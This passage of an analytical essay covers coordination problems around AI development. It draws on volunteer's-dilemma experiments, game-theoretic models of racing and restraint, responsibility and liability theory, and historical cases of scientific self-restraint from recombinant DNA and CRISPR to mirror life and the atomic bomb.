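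The number of parties may matter less when people care about the task. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired more than 2,000 online workers to rate comments for hate speech. They then offered everyone in a team a bonus if at least one member did a second round. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. Team size did matter when the researchers told workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the pay. Kopányi-Peuker (2019), in *Yes, I'll do it*, also found no steady decline in volunteering as groups grew from 3 people to about 100.

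Some people want to be the volunteer. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, put between 15% and 36% of their participants in this category, depending on the cost of helping and on whether helpers received public recognition. They think such people explain the success of Wikipedia and blood banks.

Some work on AI risk resembles this game. If one university or company publishes a good test for dangerous capabilities, everyone else can use it. John Schulman has suggested that labs start designing tools for pacing before the government gets involved, and one good design could likewise serve them all. The experiments give some reason to expect volunteers for such work.

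A shared task can go undone, especially if each party thinks the work belongs to another profession. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes policymakers who think the companies have AI under control and people in the industry who think regulation will fix the problem. The page is campaigners' account of their own meetings, so it shows that such attitudes exist but not how common they are.

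### When one party is not enough

Slowing AI development is a different sort of task because one company's restraint may not be enough, as Anthropic argues about its own. Bergstrom and colleagues say that eager volunteers solve the problem unless it needs widespread participation, as slowing AI may.

Suppose three companies can each race or hold back. If all three hold back, each earns 10, because their products stay safe enough to sell for many years. A company that races earns 6 whatever the others do. A company that holds back while either rival races earns only 2, because it loses customers and the danger remains. When all three hold back, a company that switched to racing would see its earnings fall from 10 to 6, and when all three race, a company that held back alone would see them fall from 6 to 2. Both situations are therefore stable, although every company would prefer that all three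 hold back.

Holding back gives a company an expected payoff of 10p + 2(1 − p), where p is the chance that both rivals hold back. This exceeds the payoff of 6 for not holding back only if p is more than a half. If the rivals decide independently, each must be at least 71% likely to hold back. With ten companies and the same payoffs, the figure rises to 93%. Extra companies do harm here because each cannot rely on the others enough, whereas extra parties in the volunteer's dilemma do harm because each relies on the others too much.

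A conditional commitment suits this situation. If each company promises to hold back as long as the others do, and can check that they are, none has a reason to break its promise. But if a company could earn 12 by racing while both rivals held back, it would do better by racing whatever they did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, which is what Axios compared the AI companies' position to. Knowing that its rivals will hold back would no longer stop a company from racing, so the companies would need a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the agreement.

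Researchers disagree about which game describes competition between states over AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reports Katzke and Futerman's argument that states face a trust dilemma, like the game with a top prize of 10, because racing raises the risk of great-power war and of losing control of AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which states race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off, because they would rather be first than second. On that view, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they don't change the payoffs.

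Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show that whether companies restrain themselves may depend on how great the danger is. In their model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more capable system gets ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. The model expresses the danger of racing as a single rate of disaster. Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' maximum speed, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies race and cannot sustain lasting restraint. If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unrestrained racing is not. Between the two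 limits, either can happen.

In one of their examples, the limits are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9, so both outcomes are possible. A company slightly ahead of its rival considers slowing down until the rival, which never slows, catches up. Slowing down would earn it 0.3396 per unit of its initial profits, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but that is enough to keep a profit-maximising company racing. If the rival were willing to slow down once it had caught up, both would do better.

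If the danger is above the upper limit, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. A leading company that believed the danger was this great could not blame competition for its speed. The model has only two companies, though, and a third close behind would make the leader's pause less useful. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. A company that can hide new capabilities until it releases them can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more tempting. This supports the request in *Pacing the Frontier* for tools to check what companies are doing.

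People may also respond to rivals more than to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately but raised the participant's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Participants chose unsafe development no less often when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had and, on weaker evidence, when they were behind. The researchers had not planned to test these two patterns. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is evidence about rivalry but not about how people respond to a shared catastrophe.

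### Many hands

The games treat each company or government as one person, but an organisation consists of many people, and after a failure it can be hard to find anyone inside it who was responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this "the problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any of them morally responsible. He thought that the usual answers, blaming the person at the top or the whole organisation, distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and done willingly.

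Thompson returned to the problem in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (2014) and accepted that this approach has limits, because the harm may exceed anything that the individuals did. His example was the official commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, which chose not to blame individuals. It attributed the attacks partly to a "failure of imagination" and wrote that "information was not shared", without saying who should have shared it. Thompson objected that nobody could tell from this which jobs to redesign. He proposed appointing particular people to oversee an organisation's structure and change it when necessary. He admitted the irony of solving the problem of many hands by adding more hands, but argued that if these people neglected their duty, everyone would know whom to blame, even if many others contributed to the next disaster.

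The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. Designers, engineers, programmers and others usually build software together, and they may work for several companies. When a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 killed and injured patients in the 1980s, the fault did not lie with one careless programmer. Nissenbaum also described three other barriers to accountability (summarised in Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). Developers can dismiss errors as unavoidable "bugs", people can blame the computer as if it were a moral agent, and companies can own software without being liable for what it does.

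AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, increase the number of parties who could be responsible when something goes wrong. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes an agent that sends a message to the wrong group or includes confidential information by mistake. The user's instruction may have been vague, the agent may have planned badly, a plugin may have retrieved the wrong file, and somebody configured the system to allow it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites Nissenbaum in warning that responsibility for such agents may become too diffuse to have any force.

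The German sociologist Ulrich Beck argued in the late 1980s that institutions produce this result systematically, and he called it "organized irresponsibility". In his view, modern societies judge large, collective hazards by rules that suit individual accidents, such as requiring proof that one polluter caused one injury. If four factories emit the same dust over a town and the residents fall ill, no resident can prove which factory's dust was to blame. All four escape liability, even though every official may have followed the rules, and a fifth factory would make the case against each of them even weaker.

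Beck's account is better as a diagnosis than as a prediction, because courts and legislatures can change the rules. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman who blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy. She could not show which company had made the pills, but the court allowed her to sue several manufacturers, with each liable in proportion to its market share.

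### The least-cost avoider

When no one clearly has a duty, the law can still assign it to someone. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call this party the least-cost avoider.

Suppose ten hospitals use an AI model to summarise patients' notes, and its errors cause £1 million of harm a year. The developer could eliminate the errors for £100,000 a year. The hospitals could catch them by checking every summary, at £40,000 each or £400,000 in all. The patients could check their own notes, but this would take time worth £2 million. The developer is the least-cost avoider. If it has to pay for the harm, it will spend £100,000 to save £1 million. If the hospitals have to pay, they will prevent the harm but spend £300,000 more than necessary, unless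 they jointly pay the developer to fix the model. That would be cheaper for all of them, but each may wait for another to organise it. If the patients bear the loss, nobody will prevent it, because checking would cost them more than the errors do.

The rule does not depend on fault, and the least-cost avoider need not be the party that contributed most to the harm. But applying the rule requires knowing roughly what each precaution costs and how well it works, and nobody knows this for the most serious AI risks. The rule also works best when one party can prevent the harm. In the example of the three racing companies, no company can prevent it while the others race, however much it spends. The least-cost avoider may then be a government with authority over all three, or several governments together.

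Liability can fail to prevent harm even when the right party is liable. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell analysed what happens when the harm exceeds what that party can pay. Suppose a company could spend $50 million to remove a 1% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But if the company has only $2 billion, it can lose no more than that, and its expected payment is 1% of $2 billion, or $20 million. This is less than the $50 million precaution, so the company saves money by leaving the danger in place. It also has little reason to insure against losses it would never have to pay. Governments can respond by requiring the precaution in advance or by making insurance compulsory. For a risk of extinction, liability after the event gives no incentive, since there would be no court and nobody to sue.

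A related problem is moral hazard, which arises when the people who decide how much risk to take do not bear the loss. The term comes from insurance. A driver whose insurer pays for every dent has less reason to park carefully. The executives and investors of an AI company may gain a great deal from an early release, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on strangers. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies lose only their own profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if companies also bore some of society's losses.

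In the example of the three companies, if each company expected to pay 5 in damages for racing, racing would earn it 1 instead of 6. Each would then hold back even if it were sure its rivals would race, because holding back alone earns 2. But this works only if the companies believe they would have to pay, and a company that expects a disaster to bankrupt it anyway has little reason to care how large the damages are.

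## Scientists who restrained their own work: recombinant DNA, gene editing and mirror life

At least three times, biologists have asked one another to hold back from work they could have done or hoped to do, though they faced no threat of legal damages. In 1974 they deferred some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their colleagues agreed to do the same. In 2015 they asked one another not to create genetically edited babies, but by 2018 one scientist had done so. In 2024 a third group asked that nobody build mirror bacteria, which may not be possible to build for decades. Like many signatories of the AI warnings, these biologists knew the work firsthand, but each time they also proposed a remedy.

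### Two kinds of experiment

By 1973 biologists could cut out a piece of DNA and splice it into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that copies itself inside a bacterium. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had already put off some of his work with genes from a tumour virus. A colleague had asked what would happen if those genes got into *E. coli*, and Berg could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. When other researchers gave *E. coli* an antibiotic-resistance gene, worried colleagues went to the National Academy of Sciences, which asked Berg for advice.

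He and ten others replied on 26 July 1974 with a letter in the journal Science, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974). They asked scientists throughout the world to join them in "voluntarily deferring" two types of experiment. One was making plasmids that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to produce toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a halt, in work with other animal DNA. They also asked the director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

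A biologist could therefore tell whether the request covered next week's experiment, and roughly how long the wait would be. Berg and colleagues admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. They were also holding back their own research, since several were leaders in the field and the letter cites their experiments. None of the six AI warnings committed its signatories in this way. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine describes the moratorium as "universally observed".

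### Matching the safeguards to the risk

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with some lawyers and 16 journalists, to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under safeguards. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out the principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. The safeguards included physical barriers, such as filters and airlocks, and biological ones, such as bacteria unable to survive outside a laboratory.

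| Estimated risk | Main safeguards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low | No pipetting by mouth, staff only, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols | DNA from cold-blooded animals |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure kept below that outside, weakened bacteria | DNA from mammals |
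| High | Airlocks, showers, treated air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria | Some work with organisms that cause disease |
| Too high for existing safeguards | Deferral | DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, or genes for toxins |

The participants expected their risk estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first" and wanted them revised as evidence accumulated. Anyone who disliked a restriction therefore had a reason to design weaker bacteria or measure the danger, since either might move an experiment to a lower risk category. AI companies later borrowed the idea of strengthening safeguards as the danger increases for their safety policies.

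### Guidelines with money behind them

An NIH committee turned these principles into detailed rules, which the agency issued on 23 June 1976. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks and showers. A separate scale graded the bacteria. At its middle level, EK2, researchers had to use a strain so weak that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

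The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA did not have the force of law. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH at the time, recalls in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that their verbs tended to be "shoulds". But NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withhold its support from a laboratory that ignored the rules. The first version bound only NIH-funded researchers, as the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes, and other federal agencies later required the researchers they funded to follow the guidelines too.

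By then the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar "were losing their hold on the scientists", in Fredrickson's words. Lawyers could accuse NIH of breaking environmental law if it issued the guidelines before a full impact statement, but he thought delay would be worse and issued them anyway. Only goodwill had restrained the scientists for nearly two years, a long time in a competitive field, and it was weakening when a funding agency took over. This is a more modest success than "universally observed" suggests.

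Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. An official document on patents, *Questions and Answers regarding the Accelerated Processing of Recombinant DNA Inventions*, acknowledges that the government had no statutory power over them. The government could, however, offer to process patent applications faster for firms that certified their compliance. In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Scientists and their organisations lobbied hard against them, and none became law.

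### A city decides for itself

The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set the first binding rules. In 1976 Harvard wanted to renovate a laboratory there for riskier genetic research, and some of its own biologists objected. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, loathed Harvard. According to Cambridge Day, he told a public hearing that anything might crawl out of the laboratory, "such as a Frankenstein". On 7 July the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at containment levels P3 and P4, and for a board to review them, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*.

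According to a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), the city manager rejected a board mixing supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because he thought it would breed antagonism. He picked residents with no experience of biological research, among them a physician, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a nun who worked as a nurse. The board had seven members according to Cambridge Day, and eight according to Dalton's *DNA, Eventually*, a report in Harvard's student newspaper. The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, much as a jury would.

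The board unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Vellucci proposed an outright ban, but his proposal failed, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. On 7 February 1977 the council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) by nine votes to none. It covered every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. Laboratories had to use bacteria of at least grade EK2 for P3 work, check whether the bacteria were surviving in their workers' intestines, and accept a community representative on their safety committees. The city banned anything more hazardous. It could fine violators $200 a day and close their laboratories.

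The $200 fine probably worried Harvard less than the threat of closure. The council had authority but almost no expertise, so it borrowed rules from NIH, which had the expertise, and added a penalty that NIH could not impose. Eight other cities and two states also passed laws. Cambridge later wrote stricter rules for private companies, and 130 biotech firms now hold permits there, so the rules evidently did not drive the industry away. Harvard and MIT were presumably a bigger attraction than the permit system, though officials think clear rules helped.

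### Why the restraint held, and what it achieved

Berg and colleagues had to ask only a small circle of scientists for restraint. Few laboratories had mastered the methods, and the people who ran them met at the same conferences. A scientist who broke the moratorium could gain little, because publishing the result would have revealed the violation. Researchers also had hardly any money to lose by pausing, since the techniques had no practical application yet. Most depended on one funder, NIH, so nobody had to fear that it would let a rival carry on.

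Frontier developers share only the first of these conditions. They are few, but they earn money from the work, they can keep it secret, and no single funder can withdraw money from all of them.

It also helped that the letter asked biologists to give up only two types of experiment. They still had plenty of other work, and after Asilomar they could resume most of what they had given up by using a safer strain. A demand to stop all genetic research would have given everyone a reason to cheat or resist.

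Critics have nevertheless faulted Asilomar as a model on several counts. Biologists chose the questions, and they focused on laboratory accidents. The summary statement does not mention deliberate misuse, such as making a weapon, although NIH listed it as an issue in a later assessment of the guidelines' environmental impact. The participants also did not settle whether the public wanted the research at all, which is what the protesters in Cambridge meant by "No recombination without representation". They had not consulted widely enough among scientists either. Fredrickson regretted the lack of experts on infection, who could have explained how unlikely the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was to start an epidemic.

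As evidence accumulated, the hazards looked much smaller than many had feared. Within six months of issuing the guidelines, NIH saw that they needed revising, but it had set no procedure for revising them and did not finish until January 1979. The new version exempted many experiments. According to Cambridge Day, no known public health crisis has been linked to the research since. Bob Neer, who helped draft the city's rules for companies, thinks the pause itself alarmed people, because they assumed that scientists would accept limits only if the danger were real.

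This is the best of the three cases, judged by who was named and what they did. Berg and colleagues named the experiments to defer and who should act, namely researchers and NIH, and nearly all of them did what was asked. Exposure also fell, because laboratories did not run the deferred experiments. It is less clear that harm fell. If the experiments were mostly harmless, the moratorium prevented little, and its success is evidence only that scientists can coordinate. That would not make it foolish, because nobody knew in 1974 how the evidence would turn out, and the delay was short.

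### Edited babies

CRISPR, a method of cutting DNA at a chosen place, became a practical tool in 2012. It is cheap, and a skilled fertility laboratory can use it on a human embryo. Any resulting child may pass the altered genes on to descendants. In March 2015, 18 scientists, lawyers and ethicists writing in Science strongly discouraged anyone from creating such a child while society discussed the matter, even where the law was lax. They included Jennifer Doudna, one of CRISPR's inventors, as well as Berg and David Baltimore, whose first letter had appeared 41 years earlier.

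The American and Chinese national science academies and Britain's Royal Society helped to convene a summit in Washington that December. Its organisers declared that "it would be irresponsible to proceed with any clinical use of germline editing", meaning heritable editing, until researchers had resolved the problems of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour of the proposed use. The organisers did not say who would decide when these conditions were met, and neither did the signatories of the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, who set similar ones. The academies could not license a clinic or punish a doctor, so a scientist who thought his own project responsible could go ahead.

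In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019. The twins' father carried HIV, and the scientist had tried to disable the gene for CCR5, a protein the virus uses to enter cells. The girls did not need this, because clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV during fertility treatment. A journal published his ethical principles for such work in the week of the announcement and later retracted them.

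Several parties might have stopped him. Chinese health rules from 2003 forbade genetically altering embryos for reproduction but set no criminal penalty. His university said that he was on unpaid leave and that it knew nothing. The hospital named on his ethics approval denied giving it, and a court later found that his team had forged the documents. Some American scientists knew more. Matthew Porteus of Stanford heard of the plan early in 2018 and told He that he disapproved. The Associated Press reported that He also emailed Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, about the pregnancy that April. Mello objected and asked to be kept out of it, but neither he nor Porteus alerted the public.

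Scientists often hear of one another's plans in confidence, and Porteus and Mello had no obvious office to call, so they are easier to condemn in hindsight. Like the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, they could not tell whether anyone else had gone for help. In 2021 a World Health Organization committee recommended a confidential channel for reporting such concerns. The channel would not have the authority to stop anyone, but it would have given Porteus and Mello somewhere to report their concerns.

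In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China then amended its criminal law, and since 2021 anyone who implants an edited human embryo can be imprisoned for up to seven years. Before the births, preventing such experiments had depended mainly on the scientist's conscience and on committees he could deceive.

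In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg and the CRISPR pioneers Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, called on governments in Nature to voluntarily forbid all clinical use of heritable editing for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could allow a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries and established that its own society broadly agreed. They identified who was responsible far more clearly than the summit had. No global moratorium followed, but many countries already had bans. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 countries prohibited heritable editing, some with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it.

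In May 2025, three bodies representing researchers and firms in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable gene editing. Within months, two American start-ups, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, announced that they would research editing embryos to prevent disease. Preventive said it had raised $30 million, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Sam Altman was among its backers and that it had looked at working in countries with looser rules, such as the United Arab Emirates. Both companies said they would establish safety before attempting a pregnancy. Since 2015, Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for trials of heritable editing, which blocks the trials without making the practice a crime.

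By the end of 2025 nobody had announced a fourth edited child. So almost every scientist followed the 2015 advice, and exposure has stayed very low, at three children, though the difficulty of the technique and the fear of prison must account for some of that. With a danger that could spread from one laboratory to the whole world, one scientist ignoring such advice would be enough to put everyone at risk.

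### Mirror bacteria

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are reflections of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Mirror molecules are useful in research and might make good medicines. A brief by the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, published by United Nations University, rates the risks of mirror molecules as low but those of self-replicating mirror organisms as "extraordinarily high", because predators and other natural barriers might not contain them. Immune systems might also fail to recognise them.

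In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in Science, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell but gave it up, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that other authors had done the same. The scientists wrote that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders should make clear they would not support the attempt. They did not offer a compromise like the one reached at Asilomar, because they thought even bacteria engineered to die outside the laboratory should not exist, since one failure could be irreversible. They thought work on mirror molecules could continue.

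Public funders had paid for much of the early research. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) lists the US National Science Foundation, its Chinese counterpart and the European Commission. Particle News' *Scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning* reports that two American grants from 2019 totalled nearly $4 million, and that the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation now refuses to fund the creation of mirror organisms. Several other American funders have made similar statements, and the scientists who wrote the warning believe that nobody is now trying to build a mirror bacterium.

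Much of the effort since then has gone into discussion. AAI (2025), a society of immunologists, quotes Ruslan Medzhitov, one of the authors: "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". More than 150 experts met at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, and *GCBR Organization Updates, July 2026* (2026) lists further discussions with immunologists, ethics councils and African science academies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action. Agreement is slow, and calling on everyone to agree doesn't make anyone in particular responsible. But these meetings began before there was anything to sell, unlike similar discussions about AI.

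On 20 July 2026 the United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, which bars federal funding for experiments that make biological agents more dangerous. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among these experiments. Researchers must attest in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and an independent body may audit up to a quarter of those who answer no. Violators can lose their grants immediately and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Universities that take federal money must also report privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy generally still allows researchers to design novel organisms purely on a computer.

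The policy is mostly about ordinary pathogens, as is much of the criticism. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks it could be either too loose or too strict in practice. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects it to discourage all research on infectious disease. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which quotes both, adds that scientists disagree about banning mirror life research and that no government has yet banned it by law. Some techniques that would bring a mirror cell closer also serve medicine, which raises the question of where a ban should begin. This is part of the reason Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, finds prevention harder than the near-unanimous alarm would suggest.

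The mirror life warning looks successful because it named researchers and funders, and both changed what they did before anyone was hurt. No one has been exposed to the danger, but that would be true even without the warning. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in ten to 30 years, and it is easy to renounce something that is still out of reach. The harder test will come when a laboratory is a year or two from success and has a profitable reason to continue. The United States Government concedes in another footnote that stopping such research by all American entities would take further legislation. NIH had the same gap in its authority in 1976, and Congress never filled it. A company that built a mirror bacterium with its own money would break no American law written to prevent it.

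## Scientists who turned to governments: the atomic bomb and the ozone layer

Biologists can choose not to do an experiment they think is too dangerous, as they did in the pause before Asilomar. The physicists who had built the atomic bomb no longer had that choice by 1945, because the US Army controlled the laboratories, the uranium and the weapons. Thirty years later, two chemists found that a family of industrial gases could destroy the ozone layer, but they did not make the gases and had no power to stop those who did. Both groups proposed a remedy and asked governments to carry it out. The physicists failed to prevent the bombing of Japan or bring the weapon under international control. The chemists waited 13 years for a treaty, which has since ended nearly all production of the gases it restricts.

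### A warning sent in secret

The Manhattan Project, America's wartime programme to build the bomb, began partly with a warning. In 1939 the Hungarian-born physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter, which Albert Einstein signed, telling President Roosevelt that Germany might develop such a weapon and urging him to support American research. By May 1945 Germany had surrendered without building one. Scientists at the project's Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, who had finished most of their own work, began to discuss what the United States should do with the bomb.

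On 1 June the Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, concluded that the United States should use it against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). When the news reached Chicago, the physicist James Franck, a Nobel laureate, formed a committee of seven that included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The committee responded on 11 June with *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). Seaborg later explained, in a remark quoted in Wikipedia's *Franck Report*, that they were among the very few people who knew of the danger and "felt obligated to express" their views.

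Franck and colleagues began by saying that the project's scientists "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national and international policy, but they went on to make a political argument. They said the United States could not keep the bomb to itself, because scientists abroad knew the basic physics and other countries could find uranium. Within ten years, others might have bombs that weighed less than a ton and could each destroy an urban area. No defence would be adequate, so safety depended on an international agreement, which required trust. The United States would lose that trust if it launched a surprise attack, since other countries would doubt that a government which had secretly built and used such a weapon really wanted to ban it.

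They therefore proposed to demonstrate the bomb over an uninhabited area, in front of representatives of the future United Nations. They added that if the government thought an agreement unlikely, it should keep the bomb secret for as long as possible to delay the arms race.

The Interim Committee's scientific panel of four physicists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, replied on 16 June that it could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war". The bomb might fail in front of its audience, and the army would have only two or three by August. The panel also wrote that scientists had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Both groups of scientists thus disclaimed political authority, though one opposed the attack and the other endorsed it. On 21 June the Interim Committee confirmed its earlier advice.

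Szilard then tried to reach the president directly. His first draft asked for a ruling against any use of atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It collected 59 signatures, but he softened it to attract more. In the final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), dated 17 July, he and 69 co-signers asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender after learning the detailed terms. The petition went up through official channels, and neither Truman nor the secretary of war saw it before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the Nuclear Museum.

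Szilard addressed this warning to the only man with the authority to decide, which made clear who was responsible for acting on it. It failed partly because the army controlled access to him. Earlier private approaches had also failed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and the two leaders responded by ordering enquiries into whether he was leaking secrets. La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* mentions that Szilard had also taken a memorandum to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, without success. Because the project was secret, the scientists could not appeal to voters or newspapers when officials ignored them.

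The scientists also disagreed among themselves. In a poll of 150 at the Chicago laboratory that July, 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. That wording was vague enough to cover an attack on a city. Another 15% would have let the armed forces use the bomb however they judged most effective. Truman might well have gone ahead even if he had read the petition.

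### Civilian control at home

After Hiroshima the scientists could speak in public and were much more effective. In October 1945 the War Department backed the May-Johnson bill, which would have let serving officers help run atomic energy and imposed heavy prison sentences for breaches of secrecy. The House committee handling the bill closed its hearings after one day, and reopened them for a second day only after scientists protested. Scientists from Chicago, Los Alamos and the uranium works at Oak Ridge formed what became the Federation of American Scientists, and went to Washington to explain nuclear physics to members of Congress. Eugene Rabinowitch, the main writer of the Franck Report, co-founded the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that December to reach a wider public.

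Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. Congress, alarmed by news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, added strict secrecy rules and a committee to represent the armed forces before passing it. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. A commission of five civilians took over the laboratories and factories on 1 January 1947, and the government became the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb.

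Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote the standard history of the scientists' movement in 1965, gives the campaigners much of the credit. They also had powerful allies in Truman's budget officials, who disliked the May-Johnson bill because it would have made the commission too independent of the president. Truman withdrew his support for the bill.

The Act settled who would be in charge of making bombs, but not how many. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 18,000 in 1960, nearly all of them built under the civilian commission. In 1949 the commission's own scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. A few months later, Truman ordered work on it to go ahead. The campaign changed who had the obligation, and it may have protected scientific research from the army, but the danger the scientists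 had warned about grew.

### The plans for international control

In March 1946 the State Department published its own remedy, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee responsible for it, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity company, led the committee's expert advisers. Oppenheimer was one of these advisers and supplied many of the ideas. The committee judged that a system relying on inspection and a promise to "outlaw" the bomb offered "little hope" of security.

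Inspection would be difficult because a reactor built for electricity also produces plutonium, which can fuel a bomb. Inspectors at a national plant would have to notice small amounts being diverted from a large flow of material, and guess the motives of engineers who knew the plant better than they did. Lilienthal's advisers proposed that an international agency should own the uranium mines and run the dangerous plants itself. Countries and companies would keep low-risk activities, such as medical research with radioactive isotopes.

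This would have made violations easy to recognise. If only the agency could mine uranium, any national uranium mine would break the rules, whatever its stated purpose. The agency would also spread its plants among several countries. A government that seized the plants on its territory would need perhaps a year to make bombs, and its rivals would have plants on their own territory with which to respond. The United States would release its secrets and give up its weapons in stages as the agency took shape.

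Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, which he did on 14 June 1946. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto it. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. The Soviet Union would not submit to inspections while the United States kept its bombs, and the United States would not give them up until inspectors were at work.

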